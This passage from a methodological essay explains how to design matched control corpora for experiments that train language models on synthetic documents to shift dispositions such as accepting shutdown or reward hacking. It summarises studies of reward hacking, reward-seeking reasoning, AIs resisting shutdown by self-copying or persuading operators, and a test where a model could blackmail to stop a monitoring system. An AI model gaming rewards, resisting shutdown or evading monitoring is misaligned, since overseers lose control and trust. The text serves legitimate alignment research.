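Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that stories about people can have a large effect. An automated judge rated how well aligned the models' answers were, from 0 to 100. The original model scored 84, the model trained on documents about exploitative users scored 23, and a model trained on documents about misaligned AIs from Tice and colleagues' data scored 85. Kumar and colleagues point out that the two corpora differ in genre, scenarios and generators as well as in who misbehaves, so the comparison doesn't isolate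 the effect of replacing AIs with humans. It does show that a corpus can change how an AI behaves even when its message isn't about misbehaving AIs.

### Relabelled and shuffled text

Researchers can also make a control by damaging the intervention corpus instead of writing a new one. Relabelling replaces each word with an invented one throughout, so every "AI" might become "blick" and every "shutdown" might become "dorf". Shuffling keeps the real words but scrambles their order. Both methods take little effort and produce text that matches the original almost perfectly in length and word frequency.

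Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, used both methods to study why the internal states of language models help predict the brain activity of people reading sentences. He trained small models from scratch on children's stories. Their score, a correlation with brain recordings, averaged 0.107 on the intact stories and 0.115 when he replaced every content word with a pseudoword. Scrambling the word order lowered the score by 0.004, and exchanging words within the same part of speech lowered it by 0.007. With three runs per version, he could not distinguish any of these changes from chance. Scrambling and exchanging together gave the lowest score, 0.096.

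Parra notes that one-to-one relabelling preserves how often each word occurs, which words it occurs with and which sentence patterns it appears in. This is a problem in the shutdown case because a released model that reads thousands of documents about blicks, with their servers, operators and training runs, may work out what a blick is. The control corpus would then still convey the message. If the relabelled arm matched the intervention arm, the group could not tell whether the message was irrelevant or the model had decoded it.

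Shuffling removes the message more reliably, but the model learns to predict ungrammatical text, and the resulting drift is likely to be larger than any that the intact documents cause. The model may also become worse at answering the test questions. A shuffled corpus is therefore best for testing only whether repeated exposure to words such as "AI", "accept" and "shutdown" is enough to change the score. Parra's models started with random weights and he measured something very different from a disposition, so his results do not predict how large that effect would be.

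### Separating four causes

With several controls, the group can divide a before-and-after difference into steps. The scores below are invented.

| Arm | Typical document | STOP rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched checkpoint | None | 30% |
| Unrelated web text | A gardening blog | 32% |
| Unrelated synthetic documents | A generated feature about bridge repairs | 36% |
| Topic-matched documents | A generated guide to powering down an AI cluster | 41% |
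| Intervention corpus | A generated story about an AI that accepts shutdown | 54% |

The rate rises by 24 points in all. Each arm adds one more feature of the intervention corpus, so the increase from one row to the next estimates what that feature contributes:

24 = 2 (any training) + 4 (synthetic style) + 5 (talk about AI) + 13 (AIs accept shutdown)

As with a single control, the arithmetic is exact, but each label is accurate only if neighboring arms differ in the named feature and nothing else. The order also matters, because this design measures the effect of synthetic style in documents about bridges, and the same style might have a different effect in documents about AI. Finally, each step includes chance variation from two training runs. If repeated runs of one arm typically differ by 3 points, the 2-point step is no evidence of an effect and the 4-point step is only weak evidence.

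Adding the human version reveals more about the 13 points. Suppose the stories about people who accept dismissal give a STOP rate of 45%. Together with three of the arms above, this makes a two-by-two design:

| | No acceptance | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Not about AI | 36% | 45% |
| About AI | 41% | 54% |

Acceptance adds 9 points when the characters are human and 13 when they are AIs. The 4-point difference is the interaction (54 - 41 - 45 + 36 = 4), the part of the effect that depends on combining acceptance with AI characters. A group that used only the topic-matched control could truthfully report that stories of AIs accepting shutdown add 13 points, but could not attribute all 13 to the model learning about AIs in particular.

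### If no text is neutral

A critic might object that these calculations all rely on a neutral control, and that none exists. Web text is full of opinions about AI, so a model that trains on another 500 million tokens of it is also exposed to those opinions. The group has therefore compared two sets of opinions and treated one as a neutral baseline.

Tice and colleagues provide the best evidence for the objection. They used a blocklist to remove text about AI and menacing non-human characters, which took out 9.3% of their pretraining data, and filled the gap by repeating text that had passed the filter. A model trained on the filtered data picked the misaligned option in 31% of the article-based scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained on the ordinary data. On scenarios from textbooks, the rates were 22% and 40%. They trained each model only once, but the gaps are large and in the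 same direction. If other web text has a similar composition, a control corpus of 500 million tokens contains more than 45 million tokens that the blocklist would have removed.

A control corpus can be neutral in the sense that it expresses no view about AI, or in the sense that it leaves the model's views about AI unchanged. A corpus that avoids the subject, such as gardening articles, is neutral in the first sense but may not be in the second, because training on it makes the model expect AI characters and topics less. Fresh web text contains many views about AI, but a released model has already trained on much the same mixture, so more of it should change the model's views relatively little.

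A content effect is always relative to a control, and the rates reported by Tice and colleagues show how much the choice of control can matter. A model trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about misaligned AIs scored 51%, while one trained with documents about aligned AIs instead scored 9%.

| Reference model | Change with misaligned-AI documents | Change with aligned-AI documents |
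|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data (45%) | +6 points | -36 points |
| AI text removed (31%) | +20 points | -22 points |

Compared with the model trained on ordinary data, documents about aligned AIs appear to have six times as much effect as documents about misaligned AIs, but compared with the filtered model, the two effects are about equal. The ordinary model is the better control because both sets of synthetic documents were added to ordinary data. The finding that documents about aligned AIs reduce misalignment is sturdier, since it holds against either model. The claim that they have far more influence than documents about misaligned AIs depends on the comparison with ordinary web data, which already contains many examples of misaligned AIs.

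Researchers can answer the objection in practice by naming their control and then trying another with different faults. In the shutdown case, the group could use web text with its usual share of AI discussion as one control and synthetic documents that never mention AI as the other. With the invented scores, the content effect is 22 points against the web text and 18 against the synthetic documents, so the conclusion that the stories raise the STOP rate holds with either control. If the effects had been 22 and 2, the difference between the controls would have been the main finding. Agreement is reassuring only when the controls have different weaknesses, because two web samples would agree with each other while containing the same opinions about AI.

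Some of the results in *Social Priors* pass this check better than others. The model trained on antisocial documents was rated clearly less aligned than both the original model and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs. But in the money game, when the other player had a record of exploiting people, the original model sent $3.93, the antisocial model sent $0.08, and the model trained on misaligned-AI text sent $0.71. Most of the drop from the original model is therefore not specific to documents about exploitative users, though a reader who saw only the comparison with the original model would probably have concluded that it was.

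Researchers can also choose a subject that the web covers less. Baines and colleagues invented their trading crews and charter partly for this reason, although this did not entirely exclude the models' existing preferences. This option is hardly available for shutdown, because the disposition concerns real AI systems.

### Too distant or too close

A distant control leaves confounds, which are differences between the arms, other than the message, that could explain the result. If web text were the only control, the group in the shutdown case would report a difference of 22 points and could not tell from the two scores that nine of those points come from synthetic style and talk about AI.

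The opposite mistake is over-matching, in which the control contains part of what the researchers want to measure. Suppose the topic-matched articles describe hundreds of routine shutdowns in which nothing goes wrong. No article mentions an AI's attitude, but a model could easily infer that AIs don't resist. If the control corpus produces a fraction f of the message's effect, and the arms otherwise match, then

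measured effect = (1 - f) × full effect.

With a full effect of 13 points and f = 0.7, the group would measure about 4 points and might conclude that the message hardly matters.

Over-matching can also remove part of the stories' effect. Reading about AI shutdown in any form may help a model recognize what a test scenario is about, and the stories may work partly through that recognition. A topic-matched control provides the same recognition, so subtracting its score removes that contribution. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether the portrayal of acceptance matters, but a developer deciding whether to add the stories to a training run should count the contribution, since the finished model will benefit from it. The developer's control should be the text that would otherwise take the stories' place, usually more web text.

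A second experiment by Baines and colleagues uses a very close control to test whether worked examples of a rule matter beyond a description of it. For two of their charter's rules, they replaced the documents that contained worked examples with the same number of tokens of general description. The generator received the same specification for both kinds of document, apart from the instruction about examples. The substitution reduced the models' adherence to those rules, so the examples had contributed something. This comparison cannot measure the overall effect of reading about the rules, because both corpora teach them.

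One sign of over-matching is a large gap between the scores of a close control and a more distant one. If the topic-matched arm had reached a STOP rate of 50%, 14 points above the unrelated synthetic arm, talk about AI might have that much influence by itself, or the message might have leaked into the control documents. The group could check for a leak by reading a sample of those documents. An experiment with only the close control would not reveal this gap.

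### Two opposing corpora and nothing between them

An opposing corpus avoids much of this difficulty. The group can generate the same stories with a different ending, in which the AI copies itself to another server or talks the operator out of the request. Style, subject and vocabulary stay nearly the same, and an AI makes a choice in both versions. The two arms also often differ more from each other than either does from a neutral control, which makes the difference easier to distinguish from chance.

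If the opposing arm has a STOP rate of 35%, the gap is 19 points. In a fair comparison, a gap of that size shows that the direction of the message matters, but not how far each message moved the model. Let a be the change in STOP rate that the accepting stories cause relative to a neutral control, and b the change that the resisting stories cause. The experiment measures only a - b. A gap of 19 fits a = 13 and b = -6, which is what the topic-matched arm would show here. It also fits a = 19 and b = 0, where the resisting stories have no effect, and a = 0 and b = -19, where the accepting stories do not raise the rate.

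Both corpora can push the score the same way. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents in which Anthropic's Claude either often or never games its reward signal. They then looked for reasoning about reward in the models' private notes. In their largest model, the rate rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the documents about gaming, and to 2.2% after training on the documents about never gaming. Without the original model's rate, the 5.1-point gap could suggest that the second set had suppressed such reasoning. Hu and colleagues think the second set raised the rate because some of its documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. In Kumar and colleagues' money game, models trained on prosocial documents sent strangers an average of $5.50 and models trained on antisocial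 documents sent $4.10, both more than the original model's $3.50.

In both studies, as in OpenAI's experiment with good and bad AI stories, comparing the trained models with the untouched checkpoint revealed the shift they shared, but not whether the topic or general drift had caused it. Separating these two causes requires another arm trained for as long on text that contains neither message.

Some questions don't require a separate control corpus. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains two copies of a model on matched corpora that imply opposite preferences in whoever grades the model's work. The difference in behavior between the copies directly measures the quantity of interest, which is how much the model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

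### What to run on a small budget

The untouched checkpoint needs no continued pretraining, so the counts below leave it out and cover only the arms that do train.

If a group can run only two arms, one has to use the intervention corpus. For a claim about the message, the best control is usually a topic-matched corpus from the same generator. A small effect is then hard to interpret, since the message might be weak or the control might contain some of it. A developer who only wants to know whether to include the documents can use ordinary web text as the control, but this comparison will not show why the documents work. An opposing corpus is the best control when the main doubt is whether the message has any influence at all, but the effect of each corpus cannot be estimated separately.

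With a third arm, a group can compare the intervention, opposing and topic-matched corpora in one experiment. This shows how much each message contributes to the gap between them and would reveal a shift that they share. But with only one neutral control, the group cannot separate the effect of synthetic style from that of talk about AI, and the estimates for both messages depend on that control being sound. A group that isn't interested in the opposing message could replace that corpus with unrelated synthetic documents, which would help it detect over-matching.

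A group that can train four arms would naturally add a set of unrelated synthetic documents to the intervention, opposing and topic-matched corpora. It can then test its conclusion against two controls with different faults. It still can't separate the effect of machine-written style from the effect of any further training, or tell whether stories about people would have worked as well. If the question about stories matters most, the two-by-two design also takes four trained arms, but it leaves out the opposing message.

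Kumar and colleagues trained each of their four main conditions three times, which let them see how much the results varied by chance. A group that can afford four runs and expects an effect of only a few points may learn more from training two arms twice than four arms once.

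## Building and checking the matched corpus

After choosing a control, a group has to produce it, often hundreds of millions of tokens of it, and train on it exactly as it trains on the intervention corpus. The group has to write the intervention corpus first because the control copies its properties. In the shutdown case, it would finish the stories about AIs that accept shutdown before writing the control.

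### Freeze the intervention corpus

The group generates, filters and edits the stories, then stops changing them. If someone later deletes the worst-written tenth, the group must cut the control in the same way, or the arms will differ in quality. The group also sets some documents aside at this stage. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) kept 2,457 (about 5%) of its 49,152 synthetic documents for validation. Held-out documents from both corpora let a group check later whether the two arms learned their own texts equally well.

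The group also needs a full record of how the documents were produced. Jose and Stastny (2026) describe a typical pipeline in *Shallow Beliefs*. It starts from a "universe context", a description of an invented world where the message is true. In their invented world, developers welcome reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a test or reward) because it exposes faults. The pipeline extracts key facts from this description. For each fact, one model lists document types, such as a historical overview, and ideas for each type. A second model then writes the documents. Their corpus had about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens.

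### Change one input to the generator

The same pipeline can generate the control corpus if researchers replace the facts and leave the other stages alone. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) makes this easy by crossing a pool of behaviours with a pool of surface forms, such as podcast transcripts, so replacing the behaviours changes the subject but not the forms. Its three corpora on unsafe topics differ only in their behaviours. Each of its safe control topics also has its own universe context, so the prompts for an unsafe corpus and a safe one differ in both behaviours and universe context.

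The number of documents per idea also needs to match. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a random number of documents, from 1 to 10, for each idea. If every number is equally likely, the average is 5.5, so 55,000 documents would come from about 10,000 ideas. A control corpus of the same size with one document per idea would be far more varied.

Baines and colleagues used five models as generators. Each model reviewed and edited its own drafts, and one of the five then served as the final reviewer. A matched control needs the same mix of generators and rounds of editing. But a reviewer that rejects control documents for hinting at the message will probably reject more long stories than short notices, which changes the mix of lengths and formats in the remaining documents.

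Even a good prompt can produce a control document that contains the feature it was meant to leave out. Baines and colleagues print two memos about a tie-break rule, written to the same specification except that one was meant to contain a worked example and the other only a description. The descriptive memo still includes a small worked example, which compares two named crews, one with three deferrals and the other with one, and explains which takes precedence.

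Forbidding the message in the prompt can also backfire. A generator instructed to avoid AIs that resist shutdown may write that an AI "did not resist", which mentions the disposition and comes close to stating the message. Baines and colleagues prompted their generators only with the content they wanted in each corpus, so that documents about the charter never deliberately mentioned and denied the profit rule. For a control, prompting for the wanted subject and removing unwanted documents afterward is safer.

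### What equal tokens leave unequal

After writing both corpora, the group counts their tokens with the tokenizer of the model it will train. It then shuffles each corpus and takes whole documents from it until they reach a shared token target, which can't exceed the size of the smaller corpus. Unequal corpora, such as those of Hu and colleagues, can at least be compared at the smaller size.

Tokens are the usual unit because each one gives the model a prediction to learn from. But equal tokens do not make the other quantities equal:

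documents = tokens ÷ average document length

steps = tokens ÷ (windows per batch × tokens per window)

epochs = tokens processed ÷ unique tokens in the corpus

The formula for steps assumes that the training program packs documents end to end into full windows. If each document gets its own window, the number of steps depends on the number of documents instead.

In OpenAI's experiment with good and bad AI stories, each corpus had 230,000 documents and about 340 million tokens, or roughly 1,480 tokens per document. Suppose a group wanted to add the missing control to this experiment using web pages that average 700 tokens. The step counts below assume 256 windows per batch and, for packed text, 2,048 tokens per window.

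| | Synthetic stories | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 340 million | 340 million |
| Average length | 1,480 | 700 |
| Documents | 230,000 | 486,000 |
| Average earlier tokens in the same document | about 740 | about 350 |
| Steps, packed | 648 | 648 |
| Steps, one document per window | 898 | 1,897 |

The control arm trains on twice as many document boundaries, so it gets twice as much training in beginning and ending documents. It also makes its predictions with less than half as much relevant context. (The fourth row is calculated as if all documents in a corpus were equally long.) Without packing, the control arm also takes twice as many steps, which lengthens the learning-rate schedule.

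The figure of 700 tokens is an assumption. The popular web datasets examined in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) average between 477 and 1,235 tokens per text, so the control could need anywhere from 275,000 to 713,000 pages. The group can avoid most of the mismatch by choosing a web page of similar length for each synthetic document. Cutting long pages short is a poor substitute because the pieces lack endings. Choosing whole pages by length also has a drawback, because long web pages are often a different kind of text from short ones.

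Counting documents instead of tokens causes the opposite problem. Jose and Stastny tested whether diluting their synthetic documents with ordinary web text would reduce a side effect of training. They raised the share of web documents from 50% to 90% and kept the total near 113,000 documents to avoid a confound. Their synthetic documents averaged about 3,500 tokens. If the web documents had lengths in the range that Mansour and Heckel report, and the training program didn't shorten any documents, the first mixture held 227 to 270 million tokens and the second only 88 to 166 million. Web text would also have supplied only 12% to 26% of the tokens in the first mixture, although it made up half the documents.

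### The BabyLM matched-exposure run

In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained small models from scratch on about 10 million words of either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or the BabyLM 2026 corpus, which includes dialogue, speech to children and simple Wikipedia articles. Although the study did not use continued pretraining, it shows what happens when an experiment equalizes one quantity at a time.

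With equal word counts, BabyLM had 1.37 times as many tokens as the Britannica sample. Each corpus had its own tokenizer, which explains part of the difference, and document length explains another part. The Britannica sample had 9,181 articles averaging 1,089 words, while BabyLM had 1.17 million snippets averaging fewer than 9. If each document had a start and an end marker, those markers made up about 12% of BabyLM's tokens and about 0.1% of Britannica's.

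At the same number of epochs, the BabyLM models therefore trained for 37% more steps. They did better on BLiMP, a grammar test, while the Britannica models usually did better at entity tracking, which involves following objects as they move between boxes. To test whether the extra steps explained these differences, Vaira and colleagues retrained four BabyLM models for the same number of steps as their Britannica counterparts. The first model in the table then went through the BabyLM corpus 2.91 times, compared with 4 times for Britannica, and the other three went through it 4.37 times, compared with 6.

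The table gives the BabyLM score minus the Britannica score, in percentage points. The distilled model learned from the predictions of larger models as well as from the text.

| Model | Grammar, equal epochs | Grammar, equal steps | Entity tracking, equal epochs | Entity tracking, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 360 million weights | +8.2 | +7.5 | -8.4 | -5.6 |
| GPT-2, 705 million weights | +7.7 | +6.5 | -8.0 | -11.1 |
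| Small model, distilled | +7.1 | +5.5 | -22.3 | -20.7 |
| Small model, not distilled | +6.9 | +5.8 | -3.0 | +1.3 |

Equalizing the number of steps reduced BabyLM's advantage in grammar by 0.7 to 1.5 points, leaving most of it. The entity-tracking difference changes sign in the last row, but this may be due to chance, because the original difference also changed sign, from -3.0 to +6.5, when Vaira and colleagues repeated the comparison with another random seed.

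As they point out, the run still did not equalize unique tokens. The BabyLM models had more distinct text and repeated it less often, so steps now matched but epochs did not. Trimming BabyLM to Britannica's token count would have equalized both, at least under the tokenizers they used. In continued pretraining, a group can usually generate or sample enough text to use every document once. If it trims both corpora to the same number of tokens, packs them and trains for one epoch, tokens processed, steps and epochs all match. Unique tokens also match, apart from near-duplicates.

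### Replay share

Replay limits forgetting, so arms with different shares of it drift by different amounts. It also affects how strong a trace the new documents leave in the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on narrow material, such as documents asserting false facts about baking cakes. They ran each trained model and its original version on the first few tokens of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

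That average difference revealed the subject of the training. Adding it back into the model's activations while it was writing made the output resemble the training documents. An AI agent given this information identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only question the models.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace came from something all the training documents had in common. They then mixed between 4,000 and 80,000 texts from C4, a web collection, into 40,000 synthetic documents. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace substantially. In the smallest Llama model, the trace fell to the level of an ordinary model, but the model also absorbed less of the false facts. This trade-off was milder in the other two models.

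A difference in replay share between the two arms is a confound. Suppose the intervention arm trains on half stories and half replay, while the control arm trains on synthetic documents about bridges with no replay. The control model will probably forget more and show more influence from the subject of its documents, and the difference in scores will include both effects. Both arms should therefore use the same replay documents in the same positions and differ only in the new documents. A web-text control can't fully meet this requirement, because its extra web text acts partly as replay, as in the Dolmino control of Baines and colleagues.

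The replay share also can't change by itself. If D is the number of tokens in the new documents and T is the total, then

replay share = 1 - D/T

so changing the share changes D, T or both. Minder and colleagues held the new documents constant, so the model with the most web text trained on three times as many documents as the model with none. Jose and Stastny held the total number of documents roughly constant, so their synthetic documents fell from about 56,000 to 11,000 at 90% web text and 1,500 at 99%. Neither design isolates the effect of the share.

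In the second experiment, the side effect was a higher misalignment score, almost entirely from one test in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. The score stayed above the untouched model's at every dilution and, oddly, rose slightly as the synthetic documents became rarer. Jose and Stastny concluded that too little dilution wasn't the cause. Perhaps 1,500 documents are enough to produce the effect, but further training on any text might also produce it. An arm trained only on the web documents would help decide between these explanations.

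### Run both arms alike

The new documents should enter training on the same schedule in both arms. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) uses a corpus of about 310 million tokens, roughly 80% synthetic and 20% web replay, and trains on one behaviour at a time in five consecutive phases. A control for this experiment would need five phases of the same lengths. If the control documents were shuffled together instead, only the intervention arm would end with a long stretch on a single subject.

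Tags and separators must also match across arms. Jose and Stastny put a short tag before each synthetic document and exclude it from the loss, while *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses no tag. Either choice can work, but if only one arm has a tag, the model trained on that arm can use it to tell the new documents from ordinary text. Chaudhary's Nepali experiment showed how much a single formatting marker can alter the gap between arms.

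The remaining settings are simple to copy: batch size, window length, optimizer, peak learning rate, warm-up, decay and number of steps. Both arms should also use the checkpoint from the final step, since choosing each arm's best checkpoint gives the arms different amounts of training. If the group can run repeats, it should use the same set of random seeds for both arms, so that each pair of runs has the same replay order.

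Even a careful study can fail to match the amount of training. Baines and colleagues matched token counts in their main experiment, but for a later one on reinforcement learning they trained the charter arm on 190 million tokens and the control on 50 million. The charter model followed the charter 34 points more often than the control after supervised training, and 8 points more often after one form of reinforcement learning. Both differences include the effect of the extra 140 million tokens.

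### Checks on the words and lengths

Researchers should check the corpora before they see any test scores. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep revising the control corpus until the result looks right.

The easiest first check is to count keywords. In a topic-matched control, words such as "AI", "shutdown" and "operator" should occur about as often per thousand tokens as they do in the stories. Words that convey the message, such as "complied" or "refused", should be much rarer than in the stories. If "shutdown" appears 12 times per thousand tokens in the stories and 3 times in the control, the control is only weakly matched on topic. The averages can match even if a few documents contain most of the occurrences, so researchers should also count how many documents contain each word.

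A histogram of document lengths is more informative than an average. The Britannica articles averaged 1,089 words, but half were no longer than 318. A corpus made entirely of 1,089-word articles would have the same average but be very different training data for a model. A histogram can also show a spike at the longest lengths, which usually means the generator reached its output limit and stopped mid-document.

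Near-duplicates reduce the amount of distinct text without changing the token count. They usually arise when a generator writes many documents from one idea. To find them, researchers can compare short sequences of words between documents and flag pairs that share a large proportion of them. If 30% of the control documents are close copies and only 5% of the stories are, the control arm is in effect repeating more of its corpus than the story arm.

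The corpora should also be about equally narrow. Minder and colleagues measured this by converting documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then averaging the similarity between documents in each corpus. Web text should score low, while stories about a single subject should score high. A generated corpus about bridge repairs would probably score closer to the shutdown stories than web text would, even though its subject is just as unrelated.

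### The untouched checkpoint's loss

Running the untouched checkpoint on both corpora shows how well it already predicts them. If its loss is 2.1 nats on the stories and 2.2 on the control, the two corpora are about equally predictable. A loss of 2.8 on the control would suggest unusual vocabulary, broken formatting or just the greater variety of human writing. A corpus of shorter documents also tends to have a higher loss because the model has less context for its predictions.

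A model can have a low loss on text that differs from its training data. Mansour and Heckel trained a model only on the web collection FineWeb, then tested it on other collections. FineWeb-Edu consists mostly of educational and scientific pages, and the model's perplexity was lower there (28.9) than on unseen FineWeb text (34.4), perhaps because educational prose is easier to predict. Perplexity was 53.1 on DCLM, a web collection with frequent line breaks between sentences.

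How much the model has to learn from a corpus matters more for drift than the model's initial loss on it, and a short pilot run gives an estimate. If loss on held-out documents falls by 0.4 nats in one arm and 0.1 in the other, the two corpora are changing the model by different amounts, even if their initial losses were equal.

### Can a classifier tell the corpora apart?

A classifier trained to guess which corpus a text came from can detect differences in style that people miss. Mansour and Heckel trained one to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, two corpora drawn from the same web archive with similar filtering, and it was right 87.4% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task, where guessing would give 50%. Reading a sample of documents is therefore a weak test of whether two corpora match in style.

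Much of the difference was formatting. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features, accuracy fell to 72.4%. When a language model rewrote both collections but kept their format, accuracy was still 83.2%. It dropped to 66.0% when the instructions also discouraged unnecessary formatting. Researchers whose corpora differ in style could rewrite both with the same model, then check again that the control contains no message.

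These small differences can also affect what a model writes. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier on the original datasets and used it to identify which dataset a model had learned from, based only on text the model generated. The model in each arm can therefore pick up the style of its corpus along with the message.

For a disposition experiment, the classifier should run on text with the topic words masked, since a word like "shutdown" could otherwise be enough to tell the corpora apart. Replacing each topic word with a blank may not be enough, because a story with 30 blanks is easy to distinguish from a bridge report with none. Deleting every sentence that contains a topic word avoids this problem but leaves less text. The training and test sets should also contain documents based on different ideas, or the classifier may succeed by matching near-duplicates.

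For a baseline, the group can run the classifier on two random halves of one corpus, where accuracy should be about 50%. An accuracy of 60% on the masked corpora would then suggest a close match in style, while 95% would be a reason to look for the cause. The group need not aim for 50% on the masked corpora, because the stories still contain their message after masking, and a classifier may detect it from words such as "agreed" or from the way the plots end.

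### Test questions and hidden messages

The group needs to search both corpora for material from the test. It can look for long word sequences that also occur in the test questions, then use a language model to find paraphrases. The intervention corpus may contain such material by design. OpenAI notes that Tice and colleagues' article-based questions were also used to create the synthetic articles. The gap between OpenAI's good-story and bad-story models was larger on those questions than on textbook-based ones. If the control corpus were built from unrelated scenarios, the control model would have seen less material related to the test, and that difference would count toward the content effect.

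A judge model can look for hidden messages by reading every control document and answering a narrow question, such as whether any AI in it accepts or resists shutdown. People should then read a random sample of the documents that passed. If they find no hidden messages in 300 documents, the true rate is probably below 1%, since the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. In a corpus of 230,000 documents, that still allows for as many as 2,300 with hidden messages.

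Nobody has established how many leaks a control corpus can contain and still work as a control, but one post-training result is reason for caution. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned their charter model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the lowest price gave the same answer. The model then followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. When they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored price over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. Stray sentences in a pretraining corpus should matter less, because fine-tuning examples demonstrate the tested task directly.

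The same result is a reason to search the post-training data that the arms share, because examples related to the disposition could erase a real difference between the arms. Before its second stage of training, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* removed instruction examples containing terms associated with reward hacking. A keyword filter like this misses paraphrases.

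### Common failures and their signs

Some failures appear only in the training logs or the finished models, so a few checks have to wait until after training.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The generator left phrases such as "Here is the article" in one corpus | Many documents share their first words, and a classifier succeeds from the opening line alone |
| The group counted tokens with another model's tokenizer | The arms take different numbers of steps despite equal reported totals |
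| The control was too small and had to repeat | Training loss drops when the second pass begins |
| One arm ended before its learning rate had decayed | The final learning rates in the logs differ |
| One arm had less replay | Its loss on older text rises more |
| The control text is damaged or very unusual | Initial loss is high, and the finished model does worse on general tests |
| The control contains the message | A judge model finds it, or the control's score moves most of the way toward the intervention arm's |
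| One corpus contains test questions | The effect is large on those questions and small on newly written ones |

In a later check, OpenAI gave its three finished models difficult science questions and programming problems. Their scores did not differ significantly, so a broad loss of ability in one arm is unlikely to explain their differences on the alignment tests.

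## Studies that compare corpora with opposite messages

Two research groups have trained models on large corpora that differ mainly in whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic published preliminary results on reward hacking in January 2025, and Tice and colleagues published a larger set of experiments on misaligned choices in 2026. Both groups also tested a baseline model trained on neither corpus. In each study, the comparison between models trained on the two corpora is fairly well controlled, but several of the main conclusions come from comparing one of those models with the baseline, which is much less well controlled.

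### Opposite facts about reward hacking

Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write each document around a stated fact. Four facts in one corpus have opposites in the other. For example, in the anti-hacking corpus Claude never hacks its reward and Anthropic's training environments are completely secure, while in the pro-hacking corpus Claude hacks whenever it gets the chance and the environments are vulnerable. The documents discuss reward hacking but don't demonstrate it. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would act on claims about itself that appeared in its training documents but not in the test prompt.

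They chose this design because comparing the arms controls for both the effect of fine-tuning on short synthetic documents and exposure to words connected with reward hacking. To check the vocabulary, they compared word frequencies in both corpora with those in Wikipedia and found that terms about AI and reward hacking were elevated by similar amounts in each.

The corpora are less well matched in size. The pro-hacking corpus has 149.9 million tokens and the anti-hacking corpus has 92.3 million. Each model went through its corpus three times at about 0.9 million tokens per step, so the pro-hacking model trained for roughly 500 steps and the anti-hacking model for about 310. The pro-hacking corpus is larger because the researchers added three facts to strengthen the connection between seeking reward and hacking, such as that a reward-maximizing agent will put hacking ahead of the intended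 task. The anti-hacking corpus has no counterpart to these facts.

To check whether the imbalance mattered, they tested checkpoints saved during training. Most of the change in the hacking rate came within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens, so they concluded that the extra text had little influence on the results. This is convincing as far as quantity goes, because neither arm had finished one pass through its corpus by then, and hacking in the pro-hacking arm peaked at step 64.

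The check cannot remove the difference in content, though. If the three extra facts account for the whole difference in size, documents based on them made up about 38% of the pro-hacking corpus and, if the corpus was shuffled, about the same share of its first 59 million tokens. Part of the gap between the arms may therefore come from teaching a link between reward and hacking, which goes beyond reversing the anti-hacking message. Leaving out those documents would have removed the differences in both size and content.

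### Small changes in hacking, a shared rise in reasoning

The main test used slightly leading requests that involved several files. One asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a reply counted as a hack if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults. A judge model scored the tested models' replies and searched their private notes for reasoning about how to maximize reward. Because the tested models were still base models, each prompt included example transcripts, none of which contained hacking.

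Hu and colleagues ran the test on a series of internal models, labelled S to XL in order of size, and on a base version of Claude Haiku, a smaller commercial model.

| Model and measure | No further training | Pro-hacking documents | Anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
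| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two arms' hacking rates differ by 5.6 points in the XL model and 4.3 in Haiku. Both arms trained on short synthetic documents full of the same vocabulary, so these gaps are good evidence that the claims in the documents affected behavior. But pro-hacking documents did not raise the rate in the L model, and the researchers could not explain why. Anti-hacking documents also did not lower it in the S model, which the researchers attributed to weak ability, since 10% to 15% of that model's replies were unrelated to the request or drifted away from it.

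The evidence that anti-hacking documents reduce hacking is weaker. It consists of a 1.2-point drop in each of the two most capable models, relative to a checkpoint with no extra training. This comparison does not control for short synthetic documents or keywords, the two factors that the design otherwise controls for.

General drift is possible here because Hu and colleagues noticed that training on the documents made their models less capable. In later reinforcement learning, those models ended with lower rewards than models without the extra stage, and they wrote correct Python functions less often. This loss of ability could raise or lower the hacking score. A weaker model might be worse at exploiting a leading request, which would lower the score, but it might also use pretentious language without real content more often, which is one of the criteria for hacking. The researchers acknowledge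 that harmless replies can meet some of their criteria. An arm trained on short synthetic documents about an unrelated subject would have shown how far the score moves without any message about hacking.

Reward-seeking reasoning increased after training on the anti-hacking corpus too. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the corpus's statement that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. If they are right, the corpora contain opposite messages about hacking but partly the same message about caring about reward. Removing that statement from the anti-hacking corpus and retraining would test the explanation.

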